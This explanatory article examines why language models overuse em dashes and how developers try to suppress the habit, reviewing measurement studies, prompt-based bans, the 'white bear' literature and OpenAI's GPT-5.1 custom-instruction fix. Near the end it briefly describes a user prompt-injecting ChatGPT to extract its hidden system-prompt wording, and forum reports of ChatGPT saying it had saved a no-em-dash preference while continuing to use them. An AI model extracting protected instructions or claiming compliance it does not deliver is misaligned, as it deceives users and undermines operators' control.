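# How AI Developers Try to Suppress Unwanted Writing Habits Such as Em Dash Overuse

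## What an unwanted writing habit is and where a developer can act on it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have recognisable writing habits. They put em dashes where many writers would use commas, repeat words such as "delve" and "tapestry", and build sentences on the pattern "it's not X, it's Y". An unwanted writing habit is a word, punctuation mark, phrase or sentence pattern that a model uses far more often than the writing task calls for. Many readers now take such habits as signs of machine writing. Developers and independent researchers have tried to suppress them in several ways, from adding a line to a model's instructions to changing its training.

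The habits have meanwhile become more common across the web. In a Pew Research Center analysis, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted them in English-language pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Em dashes rose from 5.79 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.19 in early 2026, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" pattern rose from 0.87 to 2.36.

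### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token at random, which is called sampling. The software then adds the token to the text, and the process repeats.

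In *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026), Mustafa Ocal, a computer scientist at Florida International University, explains next-word prediction using a phone's word suggestions. Suppose that of 100 sentences beginning "Tomorrow I will go to the", 50 continue with "gym", 30 with "store", 15 with "hospital" and 5 with something else. A program that samples from those proportions will write "gym" about half the time. A language model works on a much larger scale, and it calculates new probabilities for each word from all the text so far instead of looking them up.

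The usual conversion from logits to probabilities is the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In an invented example, a clause has just ended and only three tokens are possible: a comma with a logit of 2, a full stop with 1 and an em dash with 0. Their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If training raises the dash's logit from 0 to 1, its probability rises to about 21 percent. In a text with 50 such clause endings per 1,000 words, that change raises the expected number of dashes per 1,000 words from four or five to ten or eleven. Because each sentence may look ordinary, the habit is visible only when the dashes are counted across the text.

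Random sampling does not remove the habit. As Ocal points out, it varies how a paragraph is worded, but every draw comes from probabilities that already favour the dash.

### What an em dash is

The em dash is the long horizontal mark that takes its name from the width of a capital M. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, a podcast episode on the history of the mark, notes that it can replace commas, colons, semicolons and parentheses. A sentence with em dashes therefore nearly always has a twin without them:

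- With: The committee had one objection—the cost—and dropped it in May.
- Without: The committee had one objection, the cost, and dropped it in May.

The em dash has its own Unicode character, U+2014, separate from the hyphen, the en dash and the minus sign, so it is easy to count unless processing has removed or replaced it. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) set out to measure em dash use in medical papers, starting with PubMed, the largest online collection of medical publications. It found none there, because PubMed standardises typographic punctuation. Anyone who used such a collection as the human baseline would conclude that any model that uses em dashes overuses them.

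### How researchers measure overuse

For punctuation, the natural measure is a rate: occurrences per 1,000 words. An essay of 1,500 words with six em dashes has a rate of 4. For words and phrases, researchers often compare two frequencies instead. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, define the ratio for a pattern $p$ as

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

so that a value of 1 means the model uses the pattern exactly as often as people do. They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with each model, using prompts from Reddit. Their human frequencies came from wordfreq, a database of word frequencies, and, for two- and three-word phrases, from a mix of Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books.

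For gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google, the name "Elara" came out about 85,500 times as frequent as in human text. The ratio for "unsettlingly" was 3,833, and for "heart hammered ribs" 1,192. (Paech and colleagues removed short function words before counting phrases, so the last stands for wordings like "her heart hammered against her ribs".)

Ratios this large need care because the denominator is close to zero when a pattern hardly occurs in the human sample. Suppose human writers used "Elara" once in 100 million words. A ratio of 85,500 would then mean that the name appeared slightly less than once per 1,000 words of model fiction. If human writers used the name ten times as often, the same model fiction would give a ratio of only 8,550. A large ratio is therefore good evidence that a word is a giveaway, but a poor guide to how often a reader will see it.

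Em dashes are the opposite case, because the ratio is small but the number of extra uses is large. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, produced 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, while Freeburg's average for human essays was 3.23. That is 3.3 times the human average, or about seven extra dashes in every 1,000 words, which a reader is likely to notice. Paech and colleagues found that some models use "it's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as humans do. This ratio is also small compared with the one for "Elara", but the pattern is one of the habits readers complain about most.

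### How many em dashes people use

Freeburg's human baseline comes from eight published essays of literary criticism, journalism and technical writing, totaling 57,232 words. The weighted mean was 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

Eight essays are a small sample, and other collections give quite different numbers. Brewster (2026) analysed leading essays on the newsletter platform Substack and found about one em dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT. Goedecke's blog post *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* cites a study of English punctuation that puts recent dash use at 0.25 to 0.275 percent of the word count. 99% Invisible gives counts for three nineteenth-century novels. The table converts these figures and Pew's earliest figure to a common scale. The sources may not all define a dash in the same way, so small differences between rows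 mean little.

| Text | Dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Web pages published shortly after ChatGPT's release | 0.58 |
| Leading Substack essays before ChatGPT | about 1 |
| English prose of recent decades | 2.5 to 2.75 |
| Freeburg's eight essays | 3.23 (range 0.33 to 17.12) |
| *Oliver Twist* | 4.5 |
| *Moby-Dick* | 7.8 |
| *Jane Eyre* | 11.1 |

Whether a model overuses em dashes depends on the human writing it is compared with. Charlotte Brontë used dashes at a slightly higher rate than GPT-4.1, so "overuse" cannot mean a rate that no human writer reaches. Freeburg makes the same point, noting that several of the twelve models fell near or below the human mean and that Meta's Llama models wrote no em dashes at all. The complaint makes more sense when it refers to a particular kind of writing, because a rate that suits a Victorian novel looks strange in a job application or a clinical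 paper. In the medical preprints that Czuma later studied, 4.23 percent of Discussion sections contained at least one em dash before ChatGPT's release, compared with 20.3 percent by 2025.

### Where the em dash habit may come from

Companies keep the training of their leading models secret, so explanations of the habit rest mostly on indirect evidence and differ over which stage of training causes it. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers users. This typically includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with target responses, and preference tuning, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Many developers also train a reward model to predict which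 answers raters will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that get high predicted scores.

Goedecke attributes em dash overuse to old books in the pre-training data. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, used few em dashes, but by July 2024 GPT-4o used roughly ten times as many. He argues that in between, AI companies started scanning printed books to get more high-quality text. Court filings show that Anthropic began in February 2024. Dash use in English peaked around 1860, at about 0.35 percent of the word count. If the scanned books were older than the pirated e-books companies had used before, the models would have picked up an older style of punctuation.

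Goedecke estimates that the older books contain about 30 percent more em dashes than contemporary prose, which does not fit well with the tenfold increase he wants to explain. He also concedes that he does not know when OpenAI began scanning, and he wonders why model prose doesn't otherwise read like *Moby-Dick*. He called the account "pure speculation" when speaking to 99% Invisible. Ocal has a related theory that developers give the highest quality scores to authors and journalists who constantly use em dashes, but he offers no data for it in Drucker's interview.

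Freeburg's explanation also starts from pre-training data but focuses on markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type that is standard on many technical websites. In markdown, rows of hyphens separate sections and single hyphens introduce list items. Freeburg proposes that models learn from this to mark structural breaks with dashes. When a model has to write ordinary paragraphs, it drops the headings and bullets but keeps the em dash, because the em dash is also legitimate punctuation.

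Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash has no role in markdown syntax, so the theory depends on models generalising from one kind of dash to another. The most direct test compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The earlier version wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the later version wrote none in 9,241. Freeburg takes the four dashes as evidence of a latent tendency. But 0.49 is far below the human mean in the same paper, and a few dashes are to be expected from any model trained on ordinary English. The comparison is better evidence that post-training can reduce em dash use to zero. Freeburg also admits that the theory is hard to refute, because a high dash rate counts as the tendency amplified and a low one as the tendency suppressed.

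Some testimony about preference tuning comes from inside a company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Theo Von that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes". He did not explain how OpenAI added them, and 99% Invisible, which replays the exchange, says he may not have been telling the whole story. Goedecke checked one variant of the theory, that raters hired in African countries rewarded a feature of their local English. In a Nigerian English dataset, em dashes came to 0.022 percent of words, about a tenth of the general rate, which is strong evidence against that variant.

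Studies of other habits make the broader mechanism plausible:

- *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a model tuned against a reward model built on human ratings of English answers showed a substantial increase in every markdown feature measured.
- *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examined the construction "rather than". Human raters rewarded it more consistently than AI judges did, and all four reward models tested scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it.
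- *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that a reward model can depart from the people it is supposed to imitate. A set of superficial features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of humans.

None of this work measured em dashes. The last result also suggests that a habit could grow during preference tuning even if raters never liked it.

Differences between companies also suggest that post-training is the main cause. Freeburg argues that if pre-training determined how often models use dashes, models trained on similar web text would have similar dash rates, but the measured rates range from zero to 10.62. However, companies also differ in their pre-training data, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects. Post-training is the most likely main cause on present evidence, but that evidence consists of one interview remark, some analogies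 and this pattern across companies.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage of post-training narrows the range of text a model is likely to produce, using the OLMo-2 models because their developers publish intermediate versions. In the model with 7 billion parameters, training on example answers reduced the study's measure of spread by 42.3 percent, and preference tuning reduced it by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference tuning had the larger effect, at 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for training on example answers. If em dash use follows the same pattern, a developer could not assume that the stage responsible in one model is also responsible in another.

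### Where a developer can intervene

Developers can suppress a habit without knowing its cause. They can act in four places: the prompt, the sampling step, the model's weights, and the training data or reward.

The prompt is the text a model reads before it answers. It includes the system prompt, which a developer places ahead of the conversation, and custom instructions, the standing preferences that a ChatGPT user saves. An instruction such as "do not use em dashes" changes the text from which the model computes its logits without changing the model. Anyone can write or delete such an instruction in seconds, but it works only as far as the model follows instructions, and Freeburg found that models differ greatly in how well they do this.

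At the sampling step, software outside the model can lower the probability of a token, or discard a phrase the model has just produced and sample again. This method gives tight control over anything the software can recognise, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities and can slow generation considerably.

The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine the logits. Further training can adjust them so that an unwanted pattern scores lower wherever it might begin. The change then applies in every conversation without instructions or extra software, but it may also damage abilities unrelated to style. Paech and colleagues built tools for both the sampling step and the weights.

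Finally, a developer can address the source of the habit in training, by removing or rewriting training examples or by correcting a reward model that gives higher scores to text with the pattern. *HelpSteer3-Preference* recommends that people who assemble preference data monitor how often such features occur in it, since they strongly influence the finished model. Only whoever trains the model can make these changes, and nothing changes for users until a new training run is complete.

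Three questions apply to every attempt to suppress a habit, whatever stage the developer acts at. The first is how much less often the habit appears. Researchers express this as a suppression rate, the percentage reduction compared with the untreated model. If em dashes drop from 10 per 1,000 words to 2, the suppression rate is 80 percent.

Suppressing a habit may also make other things worse. Ocal suggests that banning the em dash steers a model away from its most polished phrasings and can leave the writing a little flatter. He gives no measurements, but his claim can be tested, as can possible losses in speed, accuracy or range of vocabulary.

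A model that stops writing em dashes may use double hyphens, semicolons or parentheses instead and keep the same interrupted sentences. The em dash count would then fall to zero, but readers would notice little improvement. Freeburg checked the Llama essays for such substitutes and found neither double hyphens nor en dashes in place of the em dashes.

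## Telling models not to use em dashes: tests across twelve models

People who want fewer em dashes usually start by asking the model to stop using them. Goedecke points to a thread on OpenAI's forum where users share their failed attempts, and 99% Invisible mentions similar complaints on Reddit. These reports show that the instruction can fail, but not how much it still reduces the number of dashes. Freeburg measured this in February and March 2026 with twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepSeek. He told all twelve to avoid markdown, but told only four of them to avoid em dashes as well.

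### Banning markdown

In Study 1, each model wrote 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics under two prompts, producing about 10,000 words per prompt. One prompt only asked for the essay. The other also told the model to write "in flowing prose paragraphs only" and to avoid markdown, headers, bullet points, bold text and lists, but did not mention em dashes. Freeburg used each company's default sampling settings and no system prompt, then counted the em dashes. The table gives the rates per 1,000 words and the percentage changes calculated from them.

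| Model | Plain request | Markdown banned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | −14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | −98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | −84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | −98% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | −22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | +2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | −35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | −100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | −80% |
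| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | +16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | none |

Under the second prompt, which told models not to use markdown, eleven of the twelve models produced none and Claude Haiku 3.5 produced very little.

Freeburg's markdown theory predicts that em dashes will survive such an instruction. This held for only half the models that use em dashes. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept most or all of their dashes. The three Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 cut theirs by about 80 percent or more, although the instruction did not ask them to. Freeburg attributes the difference to each company's post-training, so the theory cannot be used to predict which models will keep their dashes.

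It is also unclear which part of the prompt made the Claude models change. The phrase "flowing prose" could itself discourage mid-sentence interruptions. In the second study, Freeburg quotes the markdown ban without that phrase, and Opus 4.6 again wrote 0.19 em dashes per 1,000 words, so the ban alone may be enough.

A model's default rate of em dashes is a poor predictor of how hard they are to remove. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.6 started at similar rates, but under the same instruction GPT-4.1 wrote nearly 50 times as many dashes as Opus 4.6. Freeburg later describes GPT-4.1's 9.10 as its rate "under explicit suppression", which is misleading because the prompt banned only markdown. Study 1 therefore cannot show that GPT-4.1 ignores a request to avoid em dashes.

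### Banning em dashes by name

In Study 2, four models wrote essays under three conditions: a plain request, a ban on markdown, and the same ban with "Do not use em dashes" added. The rates are again per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
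| Markdown and em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Compared with the plain request, the combined instruction cut em dash use by 66 percent in GPT-4.1 and 82 percent in DeepSeek V3. Much of this came from the sentence about em dashes, which cut the dashes remaining after the markdown ban by 53 percent in GPT-4.1 and 67 percent in DeepSeek V3. The study never banned em dashes without also banning markdown, so it does not show how well "Do not use em dashes" works alone.

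A suppression rate of 66 percent sounds better than it would feel to someone who asked for no em dashes. Suppose that dashes occur independently of one another at GPT-4.1's rate of 3.86 per 1,000 words. The number in a 1,000-word essay then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of an essay with none is

$$P(0) = e^{-3.86} \approx 0.02$$

Only about one essay in 50 would comply fully. At DeepSeek V3's rate of 1.57, about one in five would. Dashes probably cluster in some essays, which would leave more of the others with none, but Freeburg does not report how many essays had none. Still, these estimates help explain why users say the instruction doesn't work even though it removes most dashes.

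Freeburg also asked four models for 5,000-word essays on three topics. GPT-4.1 wrote 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words when unconstrained and 6.97 under the explicit ban. The ban cut its rate by 50 percent, compared with 66 percent in the shorter essays. Opus 4.6 wrote 12.91 per 1,000 words when unconstrained and none under either ban.

Freeburg argues that longer essays contain more dashes because they need more transitions. But a rate per 1,000 words already adjusts for length, so this explains a higher rate only if longer essays also have more transitions per 1,000 words. The instruction may also have less influence as the model writes further away from it, and earlier dashes may make later ones more likely. The choice of topics could matter too, since there were only three. Counting the dashes in each successive 500 words would help separate these explanations, but Freeburg gives only the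 overall rates.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The two studies were separate runs, and their baselines differ. With no special instruction, DeepSeek V3 wrote 6.95 em dashes per 1,000 words in Study 1 and 8.66 in Study 2, while GPT-5.4 wrote 1.43 and then 0.75. The estimated effect of banning markdown changed even more, rising from 14 to 29 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 22 to 45 percent for DeepSeek V3. Freeburg acknowledges that individual essays vary a great deal but gives no confidence intervals. Sampling could easily account for a difference of ten or twenty percentage points between two models, but the contrast between GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.6 is far too large for that.

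A model that scored zero may also still use em dashes occasionally. If its true rate were 0.3 per 1,000 words, a 10,000-word sample would contain none about 5 percent of the time. The uncertainty is greater for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because limited access restricted its test to three topics and about 3,100 words per condition. A zero in a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 per 1,000 words. Its em dashes clearly became rarer, since the plain request had produced about eleven, but three essays are too few to establish the "complete elimination" that Freeburg claims.

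Freeburg reports checking for substitute dashes only in the Llama essays, so Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which used no em dashes, could have used double hyphens or en dashes instead.

Study 3 compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and found only four em dashes, all in the earlier version's text. If both versions had the same underlying rate, this would happen about 5 percent of the time, so the result alone is weak evidence of a difference. Study 1 strengthens that evidence, because the post-trained model wrote roughly another 20,000 words there without an em dash. Freeburg contrasts these Llama results with OpenAI "amplifying" the tendency to 14.03, but that rate comes from the test with longer essays and has no matching measurement before post-training, so it cannot show how much OpenAI's post-training added.

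Freeburg cites a 2024 post by Sam Altman on Twitter, now X, as evidence that a company can deliberately adjust em dash use. Altman's remark about adding em dashes supports this, but it comes from his 2025 interview with Theo Von, which Lichtenberg (2025) covered that July in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*. In the same exchange, replayed by 99% Invisible, Altman said that there were now too many and that "we should fix that", and he credited the change to a team that decides on the model's personality. Freeburg takes the remark as confirmation that fine-tuning can target a single punctuation mark, but a change to the system prompt would fit Altman's words equally well.

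Freeburg put every instruction in the request itself and did not use ChatGPT, so the experiments do not test the fix that OpenAI announced in November 2025. According to heise online's article *Sam Altman*, that fix works through ChatGPT's custom instructions.

### Why naming a forbidden thing might prompt it

An instruction not to use em dashes has to mention them, and mentioning something in a prompt usually makes it more likely to appear in the answer. The instruction works only if it outweighs this effect. Similarly, psychologists say that people told not to think of a white bear may find it harder to avoid the thought. The usual explanation is that checking for the forbidden thought keeps it in mind.

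In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) used the name Pink Elephant Problem for cases where a developer tells a language model to avoid one subject, the pink elephant, and discuss an alternative instead. In their example, a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities must not bring up American ones. They tested several models on conversations designed to lead towards the forbidden subject, with and without a ban in the system prompt. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the subject. On a sample of 200 replies, its judgments matched one human annotator's 98.5 percent of the time and another's 94.5 percent.

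The ban backfired slightly in only one model, the small open model OpenHermes-7B, which mentioned the forbidden subject in 33 percent of replies without the ban and 36 percent with it. The rate stayed at 34 percent for the larger OpenHermes-13B. It fell from 33 to 25 percent for Llama-2-13B-Chat and from 33 to 13 percent for GPT-4.

Castricato and colleagues then trained the OpenHermes models on pairs of replies, one that mentioned the forbidden subject and one rewritten to avoid it. After training, the smaller model's rate of mentioning banned subjects dropped to 17 percent. The test used different subjects from the training, so the model had learned to follow bans more generally. Without a ban, it still mentioned the subjects as often as before. This would fit Freeburg's finding that GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.6 use similar numbers of em dashes by default. Opus 4.6 may have had better training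 in following negative instructions.

More recent work looks at why such instructions fail. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". The instruction forbade that word. For each prompt, Rana first measured $P_0$, the probability that the model would give the word when nothing prevented it. Across 40,000 answers under the ban, this equation gave the best fit:

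$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

The model used the forbidden word about 5 percent of the time when the word was very unlikely to begin with, and in nearly half its answers when the word was almost certain. The equation describes averages well but individual prompts poorly, because prompts with the same $P_0$ often had quite different violation rates.

Rana also found that the ban itself had made the forbidden word more likely in 27 percent of the prompts where the model's top answer broke the rule, and in 13 percent of those where it didn't. Naming a word can therefore backfire, but more often the ban failed because it lowered the word's probability too little. Among prompts with a $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the ban reduced the probability by an average of 0.90 where it succeeded and only 0.19 where it failed. Some of this gap follows from the definition of failure,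 since a forbidden word can be the top answer only if its probability remains high.

In Rana's tests, the model gave a one-word answer, so it had only one chance to break the rule. In an essay, it can use an em dash at nearly every clause, so even a ban that works very well at each point can leave several in the finished text.

Two studies of the white bear effect help separate the effect of banning a word from the effect of merely mentioning it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X" and then measured the probability of X. The word was more likely shortly after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text, which the paper called a rebound. But the neutral prompts left out the whole instruction, including the word, so simply naming X might have had the same effect or a larger one. GPT-OSS-20B,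 an OpenAI model and one of the newest in the set, showed little or no rebound.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal activity. Recovery was easiest after a plain mention, harder after an instruction to suppress the concept, and much harder when the prompt did not mention it at all, so the instruction weakened the concept but did not erase it. Some parts of the models reacted more strongly to the instruction than to a plain mention, but the models as a whole did not do so consistently.

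The clearest evidence that naming forbidden words can help comes from *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), which tested two open models on 194 Italian cards from Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using five closely related ones. gemma-3-4b avoided the forbidden words in 34 percent of its descriptions when it wasn't told what they were, and in 91 percent when the prompt listed them. GPT-OSS-20B reached 97 percent when it could reason before answering and 72 percent when it could not, perhaps because reasoning let it plan around the forbidden words.

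The descriptions were at most 30 words long, so the models had to follow the ban only briefly. Following it may also have made the descriptions less clear. When gemma-3-4b tried to guess the target word from its own descriptions, the word was among its ten most likely guesses 11.3 percent of the time if the prompt had listed the forbidden words, compared with 17.0 percent if software had blocked those words during writing instead. Candussio and colleagues suggest that models following the written instruction wrote too cautiously to be informative.

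Freeburg's second study shows no sign of the pink elephant problem in its strict sense, where telling a model not to use em dashes makes it use more of them. Adding "Do not use em dashes" to the markdown ban lowered the em dash rate in all four models. A priming effect could still partly explain why GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 did not reach zero, but the simpler explanation is that the instruction made em dashes less likely, though not enough to eliminate them.

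### Whether positive wording works better

If mentioning em dashes is part of the problem, a developer could try an instruction such as "use commas and full stops" instead. The best evidence on positive and negative wording comes from a different task. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked up to thirteen models for answers of an exact length and worded the same rule in several ways. This table gives the results for the eleven models in their main comparison, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. N is the required number of words.

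| Wording of the rule | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

The plain positive instruction, "Answer using exactly N words", beat an ordinary "do not" by about ten percentage points. "Do not fail to" did as well as the positive version, even though it is also negative. Zhan and colleagues then tested nine of the models with positive sentences that were longer or put the number near the end. The original positive wording produced the right length 54.9 percent of the time and a longer positive sentence 48.2 percent. Putting the number near the end lowered the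 rate to 36.7 percent, close to the 33.8 percent for the worst "avoid" wording. The advantage of the original wording therefore comes at least partly from being short and direct.

The wording also changed the models' ranking. When the instruction was "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Freeburg tried only one wording of the em dash ban. Another might have worked better for GPT-4.1, but these results give no reason to think it would have cut the rate to zero.

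*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) gives some further support for positive instructions. In its task, a model is given the answer to a problem and must write out reasoning that leads to it. The reasoning was more anchored to the answer when the model was told not to reveal it than when the model was given a structure to follow. By analogy with the white bear, the paper suggests that the model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. But a structure also gives the model guidance that a ban does not, so the comparison doesn't test positive against negative wording alone.

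A ban can also fail when the prompt offers an alternative. Castricato and colleagues used system prompts that banned a subject and gave the models another one to discuss, but OpenHermes-7B mentioned the banned subject slightly more often with the prompt than without it.

Positive instructions are also harder to write for em dashes. "Answer using exactly eight words" sets the same requirement as "do not use more or fewer than eight words", but "use commas and full stops" does not forbid dashes, so a model could follow it and still use plenty of them. Wording that does forbid them, such as "use commas instead of em dashes", has to name the em dash again. None of these experiments compared positive and negative instructions about punctuation, so it makes sense for a developer to try several short, direct wordings on the model in question and count the dashes.

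### Whether compliance fades over a long conversation

Users often want a ban to last for a whole conversation, but the evidence on whether it does is indirect. Freeburg's longer essays suggest that GPT-4.1 complies less well over several thousand words. However, each essay was a single response, and the longer and shorter essays covered different numbers of topics.

Mann and colleagues varied the distance from an instruction more carefully, inserting up to 1,024 tokens of other text before measuring the forbidden word's probability. The rebound was strongest when the inserted text concerned a related topic and weakest when it repeated earlier material. In this design, distance can weaken the ban, which makes the word more likely, but it can also weaken the priming from mentioning the word, which makes it less likely. For em dashes, a fading ban would let the model return to its usual rate,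 regardless of any priming.

Neither experiment included a conversation with several exchanges. A simple test would give the ban once, ask for twenty short texts in the same conversation, and count the em dashes in each. A second set of conversations with the ban repeated before every request would show whether reminders help.

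## OpenAI's November 2025 fix for ignored em dash requests

On 12 November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT. On 13 or 14 November, depending on the time zone, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would now leave out em dashes if users told it to in their custom instructions. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em-dash habit, because punctuation matters* reproduces the post, in which he called this a "small-but-happy win".

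### What users had complained about

Users described the problem in *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One, who needed a consistent style for academic work, told ChatGPT not to use em dashes in any response. ChatGPT repeatedly replied that it had understood and saved the preference, but kept using them in the same conversation. Another user asked ChatGPT to remove or replace the em dash in a specific sentence, but the new version still had one. A third recommended a prompt in which the model plays a student whose professor gives a zero for any em dash. The user admitted that this was ridiculous but said it sometimes worked.

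ChatGPT's assurances that it would avoid em dashes meant little, because a model can confirm a rule in one sentence, but following it means choosing something other than a dash at every clause ending for the rest of the conversation.

Some failures may also have come from the way ChatGPT handled its settings. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), explains that changes to custom instructions had previously affected only conversations started afterwards. Someone who saved a ban on em dashes halfway through a chat would have seen no effect in that chat, however well the model followed instructions. With GPT‑5.1, OpenAI made such changes apply immediately to ongoing chats too. Some of the improvement that users noticed in November could therefore have come from the settings and not from the model.

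### What OpenAI claimed

Altman wrote that if the custom instructions rule out em dashes, ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI confirmed this on Threads. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, quotes what appears to be the same post, in which OpenAI called ChatGPT "better at not using em dashes" when custom instructions ask it to avoid them. OpenAI's sentence contained two em dashes, presumably as a joke.

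Altman's claim is stronger because it implies that ChatGPT now follows the instruction. OpenAI's wording would still be true if ChatGPT used em dashes against instructions in one reply out of ten, as long as it had done so more often before. In these posts, neither Altman nor OpenAI gave a figure or promised fewer em dashes to people who had not asked for them. Gizmodo and heise online both pointed out that the default had not changed.

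The sample answers in the announcement fit this reading. OpenAI published replies from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster of the two new models, to the same request for relaxation tips. The GPT-5 reply has five em dashes, and the GPT-5.1 reply has six. One hand-picked pair cannot show which model uses more em dashes on average, but OpenAI was clearly not presenting GPT-5.1 as a model that avoids them.

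The Threads post included a screenshot of ChatGPT apologising for "ruining the em dash". Gizmodo noticed that the apology contained one. This is weak evidence against the fix, because nothing indicates that ChatGPT had been told to avoid em dashes in that conversation, and a mock apology for the em dash is a natural place to use one.

### How custom instructions reach the model

When OpenAI introduced custom instructions in 2023, a user known as swyx got ChatGPT to reveal the wording around them, which Willison published in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. OpenAI added each user's instructions to the system prompt, described them as information the user had provided about themselves, and told the model that this information was "not relevant to 99% of requests". It also told the model to consider how closely each request related to the information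 before answering.

That wording concerned facts about the user, such as a job or a home town. OpenAI may have introduced style preferences differently, and has had years to revise the text. Still, the example shows that OpenAI can strengthen or weaken a custom instruction without retraining the model. A ban on em dashes would probably work better after an instruction to apply it to every reply than after a sentence describing it as usually irrelevant.

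Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can also put text in an "instructions" field, which takes priority over the ordinary prompt, according to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*. This priority settles conflicts between two instructions, but the em dash habit comes from the model's weights rather than from an instruction. The weights give the dash a high logit wherever a clause ends, and a ban has to overcome that logit each time.

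The invented example from the first section shows how hard this can be. There, a comma had a logit of 2 and a full stop 1, and training had raised the em dash to 1, which gave it a probability of about 21 percent. Suppose that a custom instruction lowers the dash's logit by 3. Its probability falls to about 1.3 percent, a suppression rate of 94 percent. But a text of 1,000 words with 50 clause endings gives the model 50 chances to use one, so the probability of at least one dash is

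$$1 - (1 - 0.013)^{50} \approx 0.49$$

About half of such texts would still break the rule. If the habit were stronger and the dash started with a logit of 2, the same instruction would leave at least one dash in about 83 percent of them. With a starting logit of 1, the instruction would have to lower the logit by about 7.2, more than twice as much as before, for only one text in 100 to break the rule. Dashes in half of all replies look to a user like an ignored instruction, and Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* describes the old behaviour that way.

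### What OpenAI disclosed about the method

OpenAI has not explained how it achieved the improvement. In the announcement, it described the GPT-5.1 models as "better at adhering to custom instructions" and gave one example of better instruction following in general. A user tells the model to always respond with six words, then asks where to travel in the summer and why. GPT-5.1 Instant keeps every reply to six words, while GPT-5 begins its travel advice with a six-word question but adds several more sentences.

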